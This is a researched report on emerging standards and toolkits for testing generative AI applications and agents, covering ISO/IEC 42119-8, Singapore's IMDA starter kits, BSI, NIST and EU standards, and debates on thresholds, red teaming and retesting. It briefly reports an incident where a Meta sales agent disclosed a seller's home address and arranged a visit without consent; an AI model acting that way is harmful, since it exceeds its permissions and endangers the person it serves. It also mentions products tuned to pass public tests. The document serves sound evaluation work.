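Singapore wants to fill the gap in test methods with ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. It presented the proposal in April 2026 while hosting a meeting of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. The standard is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

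BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* proposes a standard for assessing systems that take a written prompt and return text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. The standard would define terms, set requirements for assessing quality (including safety), and explain how to interpret and document the results. It would also describe the strengths and weaknesses of benchmarking and red teaming. According to the proposal, current methods are fragmented, and model developers are among those asking for a common approach.

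The support assistant fits this scope because it takes in a ticket and produces a draft. If the software company let it issue refunds, much of what mattered would be actions rather than text. The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with training data, and model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's responses.

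The standard's largest omission, a deliberate one, would be technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. It would describe only what a good assessment has to achieve. One tester could comply after finding no leaks in 50 drafts, and another after finding none in 5,000. The smaller test can rule out only leakage rates above about 5.8%, while the larger can rule out rates above 0.06%. Singapore's aim of comparable results will be hard to reach unless every report states its sample size and uncertainty.

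The project is also at an early stage. It started on 12 September 2025, seven months before Singapore's announcement, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO lists it as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. ISO plans to publish it as a technical specification, although Singapore calls it an international standard. Technical specifications are for subjects that are still developing or on which full agreement isn't yet possible.

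Part 8 builds on the rest of the 42119 series. Part 2, published in November 2025, applies an older family of software testing standards to AI (ISO, 2025). Testers choose tests that address the system's risks and work at several levels, from single components to the whole system. Part 2 includes tests of data quality and of the model itself. Part 3 covers verification and validation, and Part 7 gives guidance on red teaming any kind of AI. Part 8 adds a method for testing systems with open-ended outputs, which the general parts lack. A ticket about a late parcel may have thousands of acceptable replies, so a tester can't just compare a draft reply with one correct answer.

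### Singapore's starter kits

Until Part 8 is ready, its closest substitute is IMDA's Starter Kit of January 2026, which Singapore used as a basis for the proposal. The kit puts the testing and assurance dimension of the 2024 framework into practice, and it covers five risks:

1. Hallucination and inaccuracy: the application gets facts wrong or invents them.
2. Bias in decision making: its recommendations are systematically unfair to some groups.
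3. Undesirable content: it produces harmful, illegal or forbidden material.
4. Data leakage: it reveals sensitive information.
5. Vulnerability to adversarial prompts: attackers can talk it out of its safeguards.

The procedure has three steps. In the first, the company identifies the risks that matter for its product, decides how thoroughly to test them and sets thresholds. It can rate each risk by severity and likelihood. IMDA warns that human review gives less protection when an application produces more output than people can check properly. This applies to the retailer, whose employees handle hundreds of drafts a day.

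The company then tests the whole application and its components. As good practice, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. These numbers are suitable for finding common faults, but even if 200 drafts show no leaks, the true leakage rate could still be about 1.5%, three times the retailer's limit.

Finally, the company compares the results with its thresholds and reads the failures, because even a 1% failure rate can be dangerous. For leakage, it should break the results down by type of data, because an assistant that rarely leaks phone numbers but often leaks passwords would look acceptable on average. If the company changes a threshold after seeing the results, it has to document the evidence for doing so.

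In October 2026, IMDA added a kit for agents. It has four steps: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and monitoring and retesting. The tester examines which tools the agent used, what information it read and whether it kept within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). At the launch, IMDA's chief executive cited an incident in which a Meta agent handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. These checks matter because a tester who looked only at whether the agent had arranged a sale might have recorded a success.

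### BSI's assessment of language models

BSI writes standards and sells assessments. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported three new schemes in October, covering high-risk biometrics, language model performance, and product risk management.

BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* is an independent test of a model that the client has adapted, "against defined, measurable criteria" and in realistic uses. It would suit the support assistant better than a management certificate would, because it tests the model's outputs. But BSI's public description gives neither the criteria nor a pass mark, so the retailer would have to ask for the report.

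The retailer should also check what BSI's credentials cover. BSI advertises the service by saying that three accreditation bodies have approved BSI to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but those approvals cover audits of management systems, not leakage tests. Clients who complete BSI's broader AI performance assessment may use its Mark of Trust, which BSI markets as "independent proof that a product does what it claims". A buyer can't tell which claims BSI checked unless the mark comes with a version number, a date and the criteria.

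### NIST's guidance

NIST's guidance on evaluation is voluntary, and some of it is still in draft. NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST wants it to encourage consistent practices that make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible.

NIST AI 800-3 estimates the uncertainty of results with a statistical tool called a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version for the leakage test, the chance *p*ᵢ of a leak on ticket *i* follows the equation ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = *μ* + *u*ᵢ, where *μ* is the assistant's general tendency to leak and *u*ᵢ is how much riskier ticket *i* is than a typical one. The more *u*ᵢ varies between tickets, the wider the uncertainty, as with the earlier correction for repeated tickets. NIST applies the approach to 22 leading models on three benchmarks and finds that it often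 measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). As in a decathlon, the system goes through several events, each producing data on a property of interest. The retailer might choose one event for leaks, one for refunds and one for angry customers. NIST (2026) invited comments from people who write evaluation reports and from people who use them, including procurement specialists.

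The two drafts complement each other because a company can design its own events and still run and report them consistently. The international network's guide to automated evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026) covers less. It omits how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, red teaming, and evaluations of agents. A tester could therefore follow the guide and still use a badly chosen set of tickets.

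### European harmonised standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

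The work is late. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission's first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, and a second request moved it to August 2026. To save time, the standards bodies decided that a draft with a positive result at public enquiry could skip the final formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry on such a draft will wait for the next edition.

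EN 18286, on quality management, became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It turns the EU AI Act's general duty to have a quality management system into detailed requirements. Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, explains that it applies to high-risk systems under EU law, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management of AI more broadly. Both standards cover processes, and a provider that follows EN 18286 gains a legal advantage without there being a standardised test of its system's outputs.

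Other parts are less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for enquiry in May. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, the committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The EU has postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 or later, which gives the committee more time to finish the remaining standards.

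| Document or service | Status | What it mainly fixes | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | General method for testing AI | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Working draft | Method for testing text-based generative AI | None proposed |
| IMDA's Starter Kit | Voluntary guide, January 2026 | Method for testing LLM applications | Each organisation sets its own |
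| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, comments closed March 2026 | Method for automated benchmarks | None |
| BSI's language model assessment | On sale since October 2026 | BSI's own test | Not public |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | In use | Conduct of testing laboratories | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In use | A company's management of AI | None |
| EN 18286 | Applicable since October 2026 | Quality management for high-risk AI | None |

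### Whether to standardise now

The companies in AI Verify Foundation's 2025 pilot had good reason to ask for common standards. Two institutes can get very different leakage results from the same model, so a retailer whose assistant does poorly on a test can't tell whether the assistant is bad or the test is harsh. Companies are already buying these assistants, and if standards are delayed until methods improve, every tester will keep using its own method. Standards bodies can revise the first edition if it turns out to be poor.

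The case for waiting is that a standard can give a weak method credibility. Once companies have bought tools that implement it, consultants have trained people in it and regulators have cited it, they all have a reason to keep it. The field also changes faster than committees can write standards. Work on Part 8 began in September 2025 with text-to-text systems, and 13 months later IMDA was publishing a separate kit for agents. Under the EU's shortcut, companies may also build their procedures around an edition whose faults reviewers have already pointed out.

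Like legislators, standards bodies could begin with disclosure, which would be useful whichever methods become standard. They could require every report to state its sample size and the marker's error rate. They could then publish detailed methods in documents with an early review date.

An experiment could show whether a draft test method is ready. Twenty testers would receive the same frozen version of an assistant with ten planted faults. Half would follow the draft and half would use their own methods. If the testers using the draft agreed more closely with one another and found at least as many faults as the other group, the draft would be worth adopting. If they agreed more closely but found fewer faults, the draft would be causing them to miss the same problems.

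### Public or private tests

Anyone can inspect a public test, find its mistakes and run it on competing products. Small companies benefit most, since they can't afford to write their own tests. IMDA is adding its recommended benchmarks to Project Moonshot, a free testing toolkit. Keeping a test secret also conflicts with the accountants' rule that a report's users must have access to the criteria.

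But a developer can train a model on public test questions, or adjust a filter until the product passes. NIST's programme of tests on unseen data avoids this problem. According to PYMNTS, though, it will initially cover models that process images as well as text, so it won't help with the support assistant soon.

Public tests can also be too general. When the testing firm Advai examined CheckMate, a volunteer-run fact-checking service on WhatsApp, it used public sets of hostile prompts for a quick overview, then wrote 386 prompts of its own. IMDA's account of the work concludes that tests specific to the service were essential for finding its particular weaknesses. This finding supports tailored tests more than secret ones, although a tailored test is easier to keep private.

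When testing for leakage, testers could have most of both advantages by publishing the program that generates the tickets and keeping the tickets secret. The program would invent customers, plant their phone numbers and write a new set of tickets for each test. The sets would have to be equally difficult, which testers could check by running one assistant on several of them.

A test's owner could measure how much publication damages the test by publishing a random half of the questions and tracking scores on both halves for a year. If scores rose from 95% to 99% on the public half and stayed at 95% on the private half, companies would be fitting their products to the test. If scores rose together on both halves, the products would probably have improved.

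### Common thresholds or thresholds for each use

A common threshold would stop the software company from choosing a lenient pass mark and let the retailer compare products quickly. It would also protect testers from clients who argue that they deserve an exception.

The same leak rate can mean very different amounts of harm. At 0.5%, a retailer with 1,000 drafts a day has five leaks a day on average, while one with 20 drafts a day has one every ten days. A leaked diagnosis is also usually worse than a leaked phone number. According to AI Standards Hub, an ISO/IEC specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems gives no exact thresholds for this reason.

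IMDA suggests two ways for an organisation to set its own thresholds, one of which is the "hard gate". It applies to severe harms, such as illegal content or dangerous answers about self-harm, and requires the application to pass every benchmark prompt. An application that passes can still fail in use, because the benchmark covers only known risks and a limited number of prompts.

In other cases the threshold is comparative, and the application should do at least as well as its own previous version, the underlying model, similar products or a person doing the same job. These comparisons can mislead. If every product on the market leaks in 1% of drafts, an application that matches the average still leaks in 1% of drafts. And if each new version only has to show no detectable decline from the last, small declines can add up to a large one over many releases.

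Setting thresholds for a few classes of use may be the best compromise. An ISO/IEC technical report on "differentiated benchmarking", which ISO was preparing for publication in early 2026, addresses this. According to a 2024 draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the report aims to examine whether benchmarking can vary with a system's complexity and context of use.

Incident records could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would need test scores from several hundred deployed applications and records of the complaints and confirmed harms that followed. If equal leakage rates led to similar harm per customer in every sector, a common threshold would be defensible. If the harm differed mainly between a few groups of uses, each group could have its own threshold. If scores didn't predict harm at all, the tests would need to improve before anyone set a threshold.

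### Whether red teaming can be reproducible

The proposal for Part 8 describes red teaming as drawing on the ingenuity of people or models. A skilled tester may find a leak through a trick that nobody else would have thought of. If a standard prescribed the tricks, red teaming would become a benchmark that developers could prepare for.

A standard could instead specify how much time testers have, what they can access, what skills they need and what counts as success. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026), more than 80 experts looked for data leaks in generative AI applications by playing capture the flag, a game in which organisers hide a piece of information and testers try to extract it. This format makes success easy to judge. Another group repeating the exercise under the same conditions would probably use different attacks, but the organisers could compare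 how many testers succeeded and how long they took. However, testers may concentrate on the flag and ignore a leak that nobody planned.

Two equally skilled teams could measure how reproducible red teaming is by independently attacking the same frozen version of an assistant. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. Using a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different weaknesses, so about four remain. If only two appeared on both lists, the estimate would rise to 60, and neither report would be a good guide to the assistant's security. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

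### When a result expires

The Starter Kit recommends retesting in three situations. After a significant change to the application, the company should repeat the same benchmarks. At scheduled reviews, it can use a smaller selection of prompts. When users report a problem that the tests didn't cover, it may need to add tests. IMDA sets no interval for retesting, since a chatbot for clinical guidance goes out of date faster than most products.

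The Starter Kit counts changes to the system prompt as significant and asks for the full test set to be rerun after any adjustment made to fix a failed attack test. This is stricter than IMDA's agentic framework, which has a lighter review for prompt refinements.

Retesting at fixed intervals works even if a company doesn't report its changes, while retesting only after specified changes avoids repeating tests on products that haven't changed. A standard could combine the two, as the January report's conditions do, by setting a maximum age for results and listing the changes that void a result sooner.

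Both parts need data that testers could collect by retesting a large group of applications every month and after every change. If 2% of the applications still within their limits moved outside them each month, a share of 0.98^*t* of the results would remain valid after *t* months. That share falls to 90% after about five months, so a standards body willing to accept one outdated result in ten would set a maximum age of five months. At 0.5% a month, it could allow 21 months. The same data would show which kinds of change had shifted the results, and those changes belong on the list.

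### Whether one country's result should count in another

A software company that sells its assistant in ten countries would rather pay for one test than for ten. Accepting test results from abroad would also help countries with few qualified testers. In other fields, accreditation bodies already have agreements under which a laboratory's results are accepted in other countries. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a German white paper on the most advanced models, calls for independent tests and an internationally binding safety framework. TÜV-Verband represents companies that sell testing and would gain from more of it, but duplicate tests are a real cost.

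The objection is that languages, laws and expectations differ between countries. IMDA lists separate benchmarks for harmful content in Western, Singaporean and Southeast Asian settings. Singapore's phone numbers have eight digits, while German ones vary in length, so a scanner for leaked numbers that worked perfectly in a Singaporean test might miss some in Germany. A government may also worry that companies will have their products tested in the most lenient country.

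A country could accept another country's measurements and still draw its own conclusions from them. For example, a German regulator might use Singapore's figure for leaks in English drafts, add a smaller test in German, and decide for itself whether the total is acceptable.

For this to work, laboratories have to get similar results from the same product. Laboratories in other fields check this by dividing the difference between two results by √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²), where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their reported margins of error. If one laboratory measured a leakage rate of 0.30% ± 0.15 and another measured 0.50% ± 0.20, the score would be 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. A score of 1 or less counts as agreement. Laboratories that regularly scored above 1 would be underestimating their errors or measuring different things, and other countries shouldn't yet rely on their figures. If the laboratories agreed, regulators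 could then record how often the additional local test changed a decision, and drop the test where it almost never did.
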